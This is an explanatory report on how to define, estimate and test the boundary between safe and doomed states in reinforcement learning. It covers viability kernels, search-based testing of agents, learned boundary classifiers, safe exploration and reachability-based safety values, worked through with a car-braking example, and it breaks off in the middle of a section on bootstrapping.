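# Finding and Using the Boundary Between Safe and Unsafe States in Reinforcement Learning

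## What the boundary between safe and unsafe states is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Engineers use it to train controllers, usually neural networks, for robots, vehicles and game characters. A controller may work well from most situations and fail badly from others, and its designer can't tell which are which by reading the network's parameters. The safety boundary separates these two groups of situations. A designer who can locate it knows where to test the controller hardest, and can have another controller take over before a crash becomes unavoidable.

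A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. An *action* is something the controller can do in that state, such as pressing the brake by a certain amount. The *transition* is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Physics determines this rule for a car, and program code determines it for a video game. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and the *task policy* is the learned policy that does the job and whose safety is in question.

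### Failed states and doomed states

The *failure set* contains the states that people have declared unacceptable, such as a collision. Engineers often describe it with a *margin function*, which gives each state a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) defines the margin for mobile robots as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a physical allowance, so the margin reaches zero before the robot touches anything.

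Papers differ on which sign marks a safe state. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) counts a state as acceptable when its number is zero or below, while Derajić counts it as acceptable when the number is zero or above. This report uses Derajić's convention, in which a positive number means safe and a negative number means unsafe, and changes the sign of formulas from papers that use the opposite convention.

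A *doomed state* has not failed yet but leads to failure whatever the controller does. Because such states exist, staying out of the failure set one step at a time is not enough. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) calls them irrecoverable and gives the example of a fast car on a slippery road that will hit an obstacle even under maximum braking. Roboticists use the term inevitable collision states.

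*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five numbered states. State 5 is a crash. In states 1, 2 and 3, at least one action keeps the ship able to avoid a crash. In state 4 the ship is still flying, but every course from there ends in state 5. The ship cannot return from state 3 to state 1 or 2, but state 3 still counts as safe because safety requires only that the ship can avoid crashing, not that it can go everywhere. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a controller that merely avoids the failure set at each step may reach a state where no action can avoid it.

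### A car, a wall and two boundaries

A car at distance d from a wall is moving toward it at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². At a constant deceleration a, the car stops in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a), or v²/10 under full braking. It can therefore stop in time if d ≥ v²/10, so at 20 m/s it needs at least 40 m. Derajić works through the same case for a robot on a line and notes that a robot moving away from the wall is safe at any distance.

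The states that satisfy d ≥ v²/10 form the *best-possible safe set*, which contains all states from which at least one controller can avoid failure forever. Its mathematical name is the viability kernel, after viability theory, a field that has studied systems under constraints since the 1970s. Massiani and colleagues write that a path can stay inside the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time.

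Now suppose the driver is a task policy that has learned to brake at only 2.5 m/s², perhaps because its training reward penalised hard braking. Its stopping distance is v²/5, which is 80 m at 20 m/s. A *policy's safe set* is the set of states from which that policy avoids failure. Yang and colleagues describe it as the policy's safe working area. It can never be larger than the best-possible safe set, because if a policy avoids failure from a state, failure is avoidable there.

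| Speed toward the wall | Best-possible boundary (braking at 5 m/s²) | Task policy's boundary (braking at 2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 180 m |

At 20 m/s, the task policy can stop in time from 80 m or more, and no controller can prevent a crash from less than 40 m. Between 40 and 80 m, the task policy crashes but a better controller would not, so this is where an override can make a difference. From 60 m, for example, the task policy hits the wall at 10 m/s, while full braking stops the car 20 m short of it.

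The override does not have to act immediately. Under the policy's gentle braking, the car can still be saved until it is 20 m from the wall, when it is moving at about 14 m/s and needs all 20 m to stop under full braking. If the override acts any later, the car will hit the wall.

Both boundaries depend on the brakes and the road as well as on position and speed. If ice limits every controller to braking at 2.5 m/s², the best-possible boundary at 20 m/s moves out to 80 m, and the gentle policy is as good as any other. A boundary is therefore specific to a model of the system, and the 40 m figure also assumes that the brakes act without delay.

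### Where the policy's action changes is a different surface

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) studies decision boundaries, the surfaces where a policy's chosen action changes. They divide the state space into regions with one action each. These surfaces may not match either safety boundary, though the terms are easy to confuse.

A version of the task policy might coast until it is 100 m from the wall and then brake at 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, its action changes at 100 m, its own safety boundary is at 80 m, and the best-possible boundary is at 40 m. If it instead starts braking at 60 m, the best-possible boundary is still at 40 m, but the policy crashes from every starting distance at that speed because it needs 80 m to stop.

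The action surfaces can also shift a lot during training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, on Atari games, the preferred action changed in about 10% of all states after a single network update. Such an update cannot move the best-possible boundary, which depends only on the failure set, the transitions and the available actions. It can move the policy's own boundary, but only if the new actions change whether some path ends in failure. Many changes of action do not, so a map of the policy's preferred actions is not a reliable guide to which states are safe under that policy.

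### Why an invariant set replaces endless prediction

Both definitions of a safe set require the system to stay safe forever, which no simulation can run long enough to confirm. One way to avoid this problem is to use an *invariant set*, which is a set that the system never leaves once inside, under a stated control rule. If the set also contains no failed states, a system that is inside it and follows that rule stays safe forever.

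The idea is useful because it requires checking only one step. For a system that moves in discrete steps, one verifies that the rule's action leads from every state in the set to a state in the set. The same check then covers the next state and every state after it. Tan and colleagues stress the advantage of using a one-step condition instead of reasoning about the dynamics over long horizons.

In the continuous-time car example, d − v²/10 is the distance that would be left after a full stop. Under full braking, d falls at the rate v, and v²/10 falls at the rate 2v × 5/10, which is also v, so the leftover distance stays constant until the car stops. If it starts at zero or more, it stays there, so the region d ≥ v²/10 is invariant under full braking.

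Under the task policy, v²/10 falls only half as fast as d, so the leftover distance shrinks at the rate v/2 and the region d ≥ v²/10 is not invariant. The invariant region for that policy is d ≥ v²/5. No policy can make the region d ≥ 0, where the car has not yet hit the wall, invariant, because at one metre and 20 m/s every action leads out of it.

A system can have many invariant sets without failed states, and some are small, such as the set of states in which a robot stands still. Derajić points out that a planner which relies on this set has to end every plan nearly at rest. All such sets lie inside the best-possible safe set, which is itself the largest of them if the system can use the best control rule. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) proves that the safe set of a single fixed policy is likewise the policy's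 largest invariant set among the collision-free states. Fixing the policy also makes the calculation much easier, because it requires no search over actions, only following the policy's path and recording the smallest margin along it. The paper's policies converge to a resting point away from all obstacles within a computable time, so a finite simulation is enough to cover all future time.

Without such a resting point, one can still approach the best-possible safe set from outside. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) start with all states that have not failed, remove those where no action is certain to lead back into the set, and repeat this on the states that remain. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which some policy can stay safe for k more steps. They prove that these sets shrink toward the best-possible safe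 set if the starting set is closed, the set of available actions is closed and bounded, and the transitions vary continuously with state and action.

Stopping the procedure early leaves a set that is too large. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, hits it at 10 m/s after 2 seconds of full braking. Predicting only one second ahead would miss this crash. Tan and colleagues therefore assume an upper limit on how long it can take to reach failure from a doomed state. If such a limit exists and the transitions are deterministic, predicting that far ahead is enough to identify every doomed state.

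Practical methods build on these sets. A barrier function expresses the one-step check as an inequality, and a shield blocks actions that would lead out of the set. The *safety value* of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from that state onward, and it is zero at the safety boundary. When the safety value assumes the best possible control, a negative value means that no control can prevent failure (*When World Models Lie*, 2026).

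### When transitions are random

The discussion so far has assumed that each action has one outcome. With gusts of wind, patches of ice or noisy sensors, the same action from the same state can end well or badly. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) observe in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that membership in the safe set is then no longer a yes-or-no question. They instead use the probability that the policy will ever reach a failed state from a given state.

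A designer can still require this probability to be zero. Wang and Zhang define the best-possible safe set this way, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy with a fixed rule can stay safe for all time with probability 1 if it starts outside the largest such set. But according to Ganai and colleagues, in many random environments even the best policy has some chance of failure from a large portion of the states. The zero-risk set is then too small to work in.

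The alternative is to set a threshold on the probability of avoiding failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy keeps the system out of failure with probability at least 1 − δ over the next T steps. The boundary therefore depends on the choice of δ and T. Suppose the road to the wall is dry on 95% of days and icy on the rest, ice halves the car's deceleration, and the controller cannot detect the ice. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, full braking stops the car in time with probability 0.95. At that speed, a designer who accepts a 10% risk will draw the boundary at 40 m, while one who accepts only 1% will draw it at 80 m.

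With randomness, a state can also be neither certain to stay safe nor certain to fail. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) calls a state "bad" only if every policy fails from it with probability 1. The car at 60 m on the sometimes icy road is not in a bad state by this definition, but it is not certain to stay safe either.

The horizon T matters as much as δ because small risks accumulate. A failure chance of one in a thousand per step leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching, without a failure, a part of the allowed region that the system never leaves. If no such part exists, the probability is 0. The paper's example is a system with additive Gaussian noise, which has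 no upper limit on the size of a single disturbance. In one illustration, a point drifts along a line in random steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 and must stay between −1 and 1. From any start within 0.25 of the centre, the point is guaranteed at least an 82.75% chance of staying safe for ten steps, but its chance of staying safe forever is 0. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) also uses a finite horizon. Under unbounded noise the system will eventually enter any unsafe region, so a claim that it is "99% safe" is incomplete without a number of steps.

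### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

For realistic systems, nobody can write the boundary as a formula like v²/10, so methods estimate it, and the estimates can be wrong in two ways. A *false-safe error* classifies an unsafe state as safe. If an estimate puts the best-possible boundary at 35 m for a car at 20 m/s, then a car at 35 m is classified as safe but hits the wall at about 7 m/s even under full braking. *Conservatism* classifies a safe state as unsafe. An estimate of 50 m makes the override brake 10 m sooner than necessary, which makes the trip slower and less comfortable but causes no damage.

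False-safe errors arise most easily at the boundary, where the true value is close to zero. Derajić warns that a small numerical error there can flip the sign and make an unsafe state appear safe, so a network with excellent average accuracy can still misclassify states near the boundary.

Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. An estimate that classifies every state as unsafe makes no false-safe errors but is useless. Tan and colleagues therefore score a learned boundary on both how widely it satisfies the conditions for a safety guarantee and how much of the state space it classifies as safe. During training, one score tended to fall as the other rose.

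The two mistakes can also affect later steps of a calculation differently. In Wang and Zhang's shrinking procedure, a later round can remove a state that an earlier round wrongly kept, but a wrongly removed state never comes back. Its absence can also make its neighbours look unsafe, so the procedure protects states from removal when the data contain a safe continuation from them.

Whether a label is wrong depends on which safe set it refers to. The label "safe at 60 m and 20 m/s" is correct if a controller with full braking is ready to take over. If the gentle task policy drives alone, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s, so the label is a false-safe error.

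## Locating the boundary by search and labelled trials

The most direct way to find out whether a state is safe is to start a simulator there and run the task policy. If the policy fails, the state lies outside that policy's safe set, though it still lies inside the best-possible safe set if some other sequence of actions avoids failure. Each trial labels only one state, and realistic systems have far too many states to try them all, so a tester needs a way to choose which states to try and a way to extend the labels to the rest.

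### Boundary states found by backtracking

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al.) uses depth-first search to find dangerous situations. The search works the way a person might explore a maze, following one route until it reaches a dead end, then returning to the last junction to try another. It doesn't need the simulator's code, only the ability to run actions and observe whether a run has reached the goal or a failed state.

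The search tries the first available action from the current state, moves to the resulting state and continues from there. When it enters a failed state, it goes back one step and tries the next action. Once it has tried every action from a state without reaching the goal, it marks that state as explored and goes back another step. It stops when it reaches the goal. The successful route, with the dead ends removed, is the *reference trace*.

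A *boundary state* is a non-doomed state from which at least one action can lead to a doomed state. The search records a boundary state at each point on the reference trace to which it had to backtrack.

Suppose the car starts 110 m from the wall at 20 m/s, can either coast or brake fully, and chooses once per second. The search tries coasting first, so the car passes 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 m and then crashes. The search then backs up and tries braking, which fails at 10 m and 30 m because the car needs 40 m to stop, but works at 50 m. The state "50 m at 20 m/s" is a boundary state, since coasting for one more second makes a crash unavoidable. It is 10 m farther from the wall than the exact boundary because the car covers 20 m between decisions, and a shorter time step would bring it closer.

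The search can also err on the conservative side by labelling safe states as unsafe. It never explores a state twice along the same route, so it treats a loop as a dead end. A robot may be able to wait safely forever in a blocked corridor, but the search gives the corridor the same label as a fatal drop.

Random outcomes can cause the opposite error, because one try of an action may miss a dangerous result. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in all n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it with confidence c, the search has to repeat the action log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) times, rounded up. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, Tappler and colleagues calculate 22 repetitions of every action in every state. At the same confidence, a 5% chance of ice in each trial would require 45 repetitions, and a one-in-a-thousand outcome would require 2,302. The designer must therefore know or guess the smallest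 p in advance. The confidence also applies to each rare outcome separately. If the search finds each of ten outcomes independently with probability 0.9, it finds all ten only 35% of the time.

### Testing Super Mario agents at their boundary states

The search needs only the simulator, not a policy. The boundary states it finds then serve as starting points for testing a trained agent. A test replays the reference trace up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent, and fails if the agent reaches a failed state within a set number of steps. Tappler and colleagues do not test from doomed states, because every agent would fail there. At a boundary state, some policy still has a chance of surviving, so repeated failures from there suggest that the agent is at fault. In the car example at 20 m/s, such failures occur between 40 and 80 m.

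They applied the method to agents that play the first level of Super Mario Bros., each with a different set of available actions. The smallest set contained only running fast and jumping to the right, while the largest also had slow running and the up and down buttons. After 80,000 training episodes, the testers gave each agent 40 steps from each boundary state and repeated every test ten times. The agent with the largest action set failed in about 38% of these tests and the agent with the smallest in 10%. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

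Agents failed least often at the early boundary states, which they had explored most during training. Starting the agent slightly before or after a boundary state revealed failures that the basic tests had missed. In the game's second level, which has more boundary states, even the safest agent failed almost every time at several of them. An average failure rate can therefore hide states where an agent nearly always dies.

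Reward was only a rough guide to safety. Across all agents, four stages of training and all test suites, the correlation between average reward and failure rate was −0.7, so agents that earned more usually failed less. But among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest one earned the lowest reward. The testers also tried a reward scheme that penalized losing a life more heavily relative to what an agent could gain. Agents failed more often under this scheme in all but one comparison, although the testers had expected safer play.

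### Searching many runs instead of one

A single reference trace shows only the dangers near one route. In the car example, a trace that approaches the wall at 20 m/s gives no information about approaching it at 30 m/s. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They add that a trace that solves the task may be hard to find, and that trying every action repeatedly takes a lot of computation when there are many actions.

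Their own method, STARLA, searches the agent's runs for failures with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates, combines them and makes small random changes. In their experiments it starts from 1,500 random runs of the trained agent. Three scores identify promising runs:

- a low total reward
- a high probability of failure, as predicted by a separate classifier
- a small gap between the agent's preference for its chosen action and for the runner-up, since a slight disturbance could then change the choice

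The algorithm combines two runs by joining the start of one to the end of another where the agent's estimates of future reward nearly match. It changes a run by shifting one state slightly, for example by tilting a pole a little further, and letting the agent continue from there. At the end, the testers execute the most suspicious runs to see whether they really fail.

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and failure means running off the track. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must climb the hill on its right, and failure means crossing the left edge. Both methods could execute the same number of runs. The table gives the average number of failing runs each found.

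| Exercise | Are the initial random runs part of the budget? | STARLA | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | No | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | Yes | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | No | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | Yes | 657 | 591 |

The advantage is modest, ranging from 11% to 32%, and was measured on agents that failed often. About a third of the random Cart-Pole runs ended in failure because the standard reward hardly discourages leaving the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures in real applications. Guided search should matter more there, but these experiments don't measure how much more.

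Some of the failures may also be artificial. When the agent departed from a run that STARLA had assembled, the testers replaced the agent's observation with the state from that run. They justify this by the similarity of the two states, whose cosine distance was below 0.25 in 94% of Cart-Pole cases. A distance of 0.25 still allows an angle of about 41 degrees between the two state vectors, so a few of these failures may need observations that the agent would never receive.

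The search also produced readable descriptions of failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues grouped similar states and trained decision trees to separate failing runs from successful ones through a series of yes-or-no questions. In Cart-Pole, the trees reached a median precision and recall of almost 99%. One rule describes a cart near the right edge with its pole leaning far to the right. To keep the pole up, the agent has to push the cart off the track.

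*Search-based testing* is now a common name for these methods. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, describes it as a search, often guided by machine learning and genetic algorithms, for situations in which an agent fails. The search produces a list of dangerous states or runs, but a controller that must act in a new state needs a boundary that also covers the states between those on the list.

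### Fitting a boundary to labelled states

A classifier trained on states labelled safe or unsafe learns a function whose sign predicts the label of any other state. The boundary is where the function equals zero.

Trial runs of the task policy provide labels for that policy's safe set. Labels for the best-possible safe set require either a search over all controllers or an exact reachability computation, which determines whether failure is unavoidable from each state on a grid.

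Toufighi, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, used exact computation only for training. Their robot has one forward-facing camera and no map. A network is trained to predict, from the current image and speed, which nearby waypoints (short-term destinations) the robot can safely head for.

They generated the training data in detailed 3D scans of real buildings, where the map is available:

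1. Place a simulated robot at a random position, heading and speed, and record its camera image.
2. Pick waypoints that it could reach within six seconds, and plan a smooth path to each.
3. Label a waypoint safe if the whole path stays out of the region where a collision is unavoidable under the worst allowed disturbance, and unsafe otherwise.

Checking the whole path matters because a robot can pass through a doomed state on the way to a waypoint that looks safe in itself.

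The network outputs the coefficients of a cubic polynomial in the waypoint's coordinates, which describes the whole boundary for a given image and speed, instead of classifying each waypoint separately. Toufighi and colleagues trained it with the loss function of a support vector machine, a classifier designed to leave a wide gap between the two classes. If the label l is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, and s is the polynomial's value at the waypoint, the loss is max(0, 1 − l·s). It is zero only when the waypoint is on the correct side and s has a magnitude of at least 1. A waypoint that is barely on the correct side still adds to the loss, so training pushes the boundary away from the labelled points on both sides.

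After training on 175,000 examples, the network classified 85.7% of waypoints correctly in simulation. It identified 91.2% of the unsafe ones and misclassified the rest, about one in eleven, as safe. A plain classifier that took the waypoint as an input and drew no explicit boundary did slightly better, classifying 86.0% of waypoints correctly and identifying 93.8% of the unsafe ones. Toufighi and colleagues prefer the explicit boundary because a human operator can see it drawn over the camera image.

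The predicted unsafe region grew with speed, as stopping distance does. A program that only recognises obstacles in an image would not produce this effect. Toufighi and colleagues also ran the network on a real robot in university buildings that were not in the training data. They drove the robot by remote control and reported only example images of the predicted boundaries, so the error rate outside simulation is unknown. A network that misses one danger in eleven could assist an operator but should not be the only protection against a collision.

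### Why trials should concentrate near the boundary

Random trials find a boundary inefficiently, because most of them land where the outcome is already obvious. At 20 m/s, the task policy's boundary is at 80 m. If a tester searches for it by picking starting distances at random between 0 and 200 m, only 1% of the trials will start within a metre of it. After eight trials, the gap between the farthest crash and the nearest safe stop will average about 44 m.

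The tester can do much better by starting each trial halfway between the farthest known crash and the nearest known safe stop. Each trial halves the gap, so eight trials narrow it from 200 m to less than 1 m. This relies on a single point separating all crashes from all safe stops.

Runs from the policy's usual starting points can be even less informative than runs from random ones. A well-trained policy stays far from failure most of the time, so these runs may contain thousands of safe states and hardly any unsafe ones. A classifier trained on them could label every state safe and still score well.

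With more than one or two state variables, the boundary is a surface, and there is no simple midpoint to try next. *Active learning* instead uses the current classifier to choose the next trial. The tester runs a trial at the state where the classifier's output is closest to zero, adds the result to the data, retrains the classifier and repeats.

Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, tested this on a simulated race in which one drone tries to overtake another before a gate. They already had a learned function that estimated which starting states would let the drone's policy succeed without breaking its safety constraints. To correct that estimate, they chose states where the estimated value was near zero and ran the policy for 30 steps from each. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen states.

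Both strategies needed a similar number of trials to meet the procedure's statistical stopping rule, but the boundary trials tended to produce a more accurate set, with fewer unsafe states called safe and fewer safe states called unsafe. The stopping rule depends partly on a separate collection of labelled states, so better-chosen trials do not necessarily trigger it sooner. The experiments varied only two to four of the drones' 12 state variables at a time, so they do not show how large the benefit would be across the full state space.

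A tester who concentrates on the estimated boundary may miss an isolated unsafe region, such as an icy patch 150 m from the wall. If the classifier confidently labels the region safe, its output there is far from zero, and the tester may never try it. Some trials should therefore go to randomly chosen states, and Deglurkar and colleagues included a random element in their selection.

### Expanding a safe region without leaving it

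A trial on the unsafe side of the boundary uses only computing time in a simulator, but it can destroy a real car. Tests on hardware therefore have to start in a region already known to be safe and work outward.

Many methods for locating the boundary use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value for each input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. This uncertainty grows with distance from past measurements. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (2024) proposes using the model to find inputs that are safe with at least a chosen probability, then testing the most informative of them. The required probability should be higher if a violation could damage the machine than if it would only cause a delay.

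Suppose tests at speeds up to 10 m/s have measured a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², and engineers know that this figure changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each additional metre per second. At 12 m/s the deceleration must be at least 4.8 m/s², so the car can stop within 15 m and a test from that distance is safe. At 20 m/s the guaranteed deceleration is only 4 m/s², so the test needs 50 m, even though the car can actually stop in 40 m. Each new measurement reduces the extra distance required for the next test.

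*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to enlarge the known safe region of one fixed controller. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended it to a policy that improves during the process. Both groups look for a *region of attraction*, an invariant set from which the system eventually settles at a goal state. Settling at the goal requires more than avoiding failure, so the region can be smaller than the policy's safe set.

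To prove that the system stays inside a region, researchers use a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If the policy lowers the function's value at every step from every state where it is below some level c, the system can't leave that set of states, so the set is *invariant*. A mechanical system's energy is often a suitable function.

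The true dynamics are only partly known, so the 2017 method repeats the following steps:

1. Use the Gaussian process to calculate the greatest height that the system could plausibly have after its next step.
2. Check on a grid of states that even this greatest height is lower than the current one, with a reserve that covers the states between grid points.
3. Take the largest level c below which every grid state passes the check.
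4. Among the states and actions that should keep the system below c, test the one with the most uncertain result, then update the model and the policy.

If a test brings the system close to the edge of the region, the current policy takes over as the backup controller. New measurements reduce the uncertainty, so more states pass the check and the region grows.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no test drives the system out of it. They also prove that an idealised version of the method eventually finds a region at least as large as could be found by knowing the results of actions inside the safe set to within a small error.

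These guarantees require the dynamics and the policy to be *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The size of the reserve in step 2 depends on this multiple. For the exploration proof, the unknown part of the dynamics must belong to a class of smooth functions defined by the Gaussian process, and its complexity must have a known limit. The designer must also supply an initial policy that is safe in some small region, and the sensors must measure the full state.

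A car that drives from dry asphalt onto ice breaks the smoothness assumption that the proof depends on. Its braking force drops suddenly at the edge of the ice, and no number of measurements on the dry side would predict this. The method would then allow a test that ends in a crash.

Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. The motor is too weak to recover the rod beyond a certain angle. Their initial model underestimated the mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the known safe region had grown considerably but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. They used narrower uncertainty ranges than the proof requires, because the wider ranges made learning slow. As a result, the high-probability guarantee applied to each state separately instead of to all states together.

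The grid also restricts the method to small systems. With 100 values for each variable, a pendulum described by angle and speed has 10,000 grid states, while the drone race, with 12 variables, would have 10²⁴. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary.

In a model with a finite number of states, safe expansion must also ensure that the agent can get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) points out that an agent may enter a state that is safe in itself and find no safe action there. Its method therefore adds a state only if the agent can reach it from the known safe set and return to that set through safe states. A rover that could drive into a crater but not back out would stay out, even if the crater floor were safe.

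*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies the same principle but replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network that also estimates its uncertainty. The controller explores uncertain conditions only while its pessimistic predictions satisfy the safety constraints, and it keeps pursuing its main task while exploring.

### Safe zones: the states a policy rarely leaves

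A tester with a limited budget may want to know which states a policy uses. In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz define a *safe zone* as a small set of states that most of a policy's runs never leave. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and random transitions. The *escape probability* of a set is the chance that a run visits a state outside it. The task is to find the smallest set whose escape probability is at most a given limit ρ.

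A manufacturer could test every state in an assembly robot's safe zone and have the robot call an operator whenever it leaves the zone. If the zone is small and the robot rarely leaves it, testing and supervision both take little work.

Despite its name, a safe zone can contain unsafe states, because its definition includes no failure set. If the task policy always starts 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, every run ends in a crash, and the zone contains the crash. States outside the zone may be unusual but harmless. A tester can therefore use a safe zone to decide where to look, but the states inside it still need safety labels.

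Choosing the most frequently visited states fails because a single missing state breaks every run that passes through it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a reduced version of an office program that keeps the most popular 90% of states but leaves out the one for saving a file. Collecting all the states from a sample of runs makes the set much too large, because each unusual run can add many states that hardly any other run uses.

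Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Cohen and colleagues prove this using the clique problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a network in which every point has d links contains a clique of k points, meaning k points that are all linked to one another.

A walker starts at one of the k points and follows random links for two steps. If the points form a clique, k − 1 of the d links from each point stay within the group, so the walker remains inside with probability ((k − 1)/d)². If any link between the points is missing, the probability is lower. An algorithm that could always find the best safe zone would therefore also find cliques. The problem is hard even when all the transition probabilities are known and each run lasts only two steps.

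An approximate solution is much easier to find. The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues starts with a set containing only the initial state and samples runs of the policy. If a run contains n states that are not yet in the set, the algorithm adds them all with probability 1/n and otherwise discards the run. It stops when the estimated escape probability falls to about 2ρ.

The 1/n rule, which accepts a run containing n new states with probability 1/n, keeps the set small. The best possible set has k* states and an escape probability of at most ρ. Until the algorithm stops, more than a fraction 2ρ of all runs contain a new state. At most a fraction ρ leave the best set, so at least half of the runs with new states lie entirely inside it. Each run with new states adds one state on average, whatever its length, so the algorithm adds, on average, at least as many states from the best set as from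 outside it. The best set has only k* states, so the expected total is at most about 2k*.

If 100 states are enough to contain 95% of runs, the algorithm will find a set that contains roughly 90% of runs and has, on average, about 200 states or fewer. Repeating the algorithm and keeping the smallest set makes a much larger one unlikely.

Cohen and colleagues also tried the algorithm on a grid of 900 squares, where an agent walks toward a goal and drifts downward on 10% of its steps. A zone of 250 squares contained more than 80% of the runs. When they limited the zone to 60 squares, the algorithm still captured several whole routes, while choosing the most probable squares produced disconnected pieces that contained no complete run.

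## Learning the boundary as a value function

A labelled trial classifies one starting state as safe or unsafe. Reinforcement learning usually uses a more detailed *value function*, which assigns each state a number that summarizes what will happen from there. For safety, the useful number is the safety value, the smallest margin that will occur from a state onward. Its sign gives the label, and its size shows how much room is left. A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates this number, or the probability of failure, from experience.

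### The safety value equation

If the controller always picks the best available action, the safety value V of a state x satisfies

V(x) = min{margin(x), max over actions of V(next state)}.

The smallest margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the smallest margin from the next step on. The controller can influence only the later margins, so the maximum applies only to them.

In the car example, let the margin be the distance to the wall, negative if the car would have gone through it. Under full braking, the smallest margin for a car at distance d and speed v is d − v²/10, which is its safety value. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the value is 10 m. One second of full braking takes the car to 32.5 m at 15 m/s, where the value is still 10 m. One second of coasting takes it to 30 m at 20 m/s, where the value is −10 m. A controller that uses the safety value can therefore reject coasting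 by checking the state one second ahead, even though the crash would come later.

The zero level of V is the best-possible boundary. If V is zero or more at a state, the margin there is not negative and some action leads to another state where V is zero or more. A controller that keeps choosing such actions therefore never fails. If V is negative, every sequence of actions leads to a negative margin, so the state has failed or is doomed.

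Replacing the maximum over actions with the action a policy takes gives the boundary for that policy. For the task policy that brakes at 2.5 m/s², the safety value is d − v²/5. At 60 m and 20 m/s, this value is −20 m, while the best possible value is +20 m. A critic trained on the policy's actions and one trained on the best actions should give this state values of opposite sign, so a user has to know which value a network has learned.

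### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid

Control engineers compute safety values with *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. In continuous time, the equation above becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of states using a model of the system. The method can also account for disturbances such as wind by assuming the worst disturbance within stated limits at every moment, so the resulting boundary holds for any disturbance within those limits.

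The computation starts with each grid state's margin as its estimate and applies the equation repeatedly. After k rounds, the estimate is the highest minimum margin achievable over the next k steps. For a car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with one-second steps, the estimate falls from 30 to 12.5, 0, −7.5 and finally −10. This is Wang and Zhang's shrinking procedure with numbers instead of sets.

Like the grid that Berkenkamp and colleagues used, this one grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, five variables need ten billion grid states and six need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the grid method on systems with at most six state variables. A neural network needs no grid, and the survey lists learned safety values for systems with 18 state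 variables and, when the state includes laser range readings, 112. But unlike the grid method, a network gives no assurance that the answer is close to correct everywhere.

### Why the equation cannot be learned directly

A value network usually learns by *bootstrapping*. Training takes one observed step, computes the equation's right-hand side using the network's current estimate for the next state, and moves its estimate for the present state toward the result. This works for ordinary rewards because the update is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to any two value functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. The equation therefore has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

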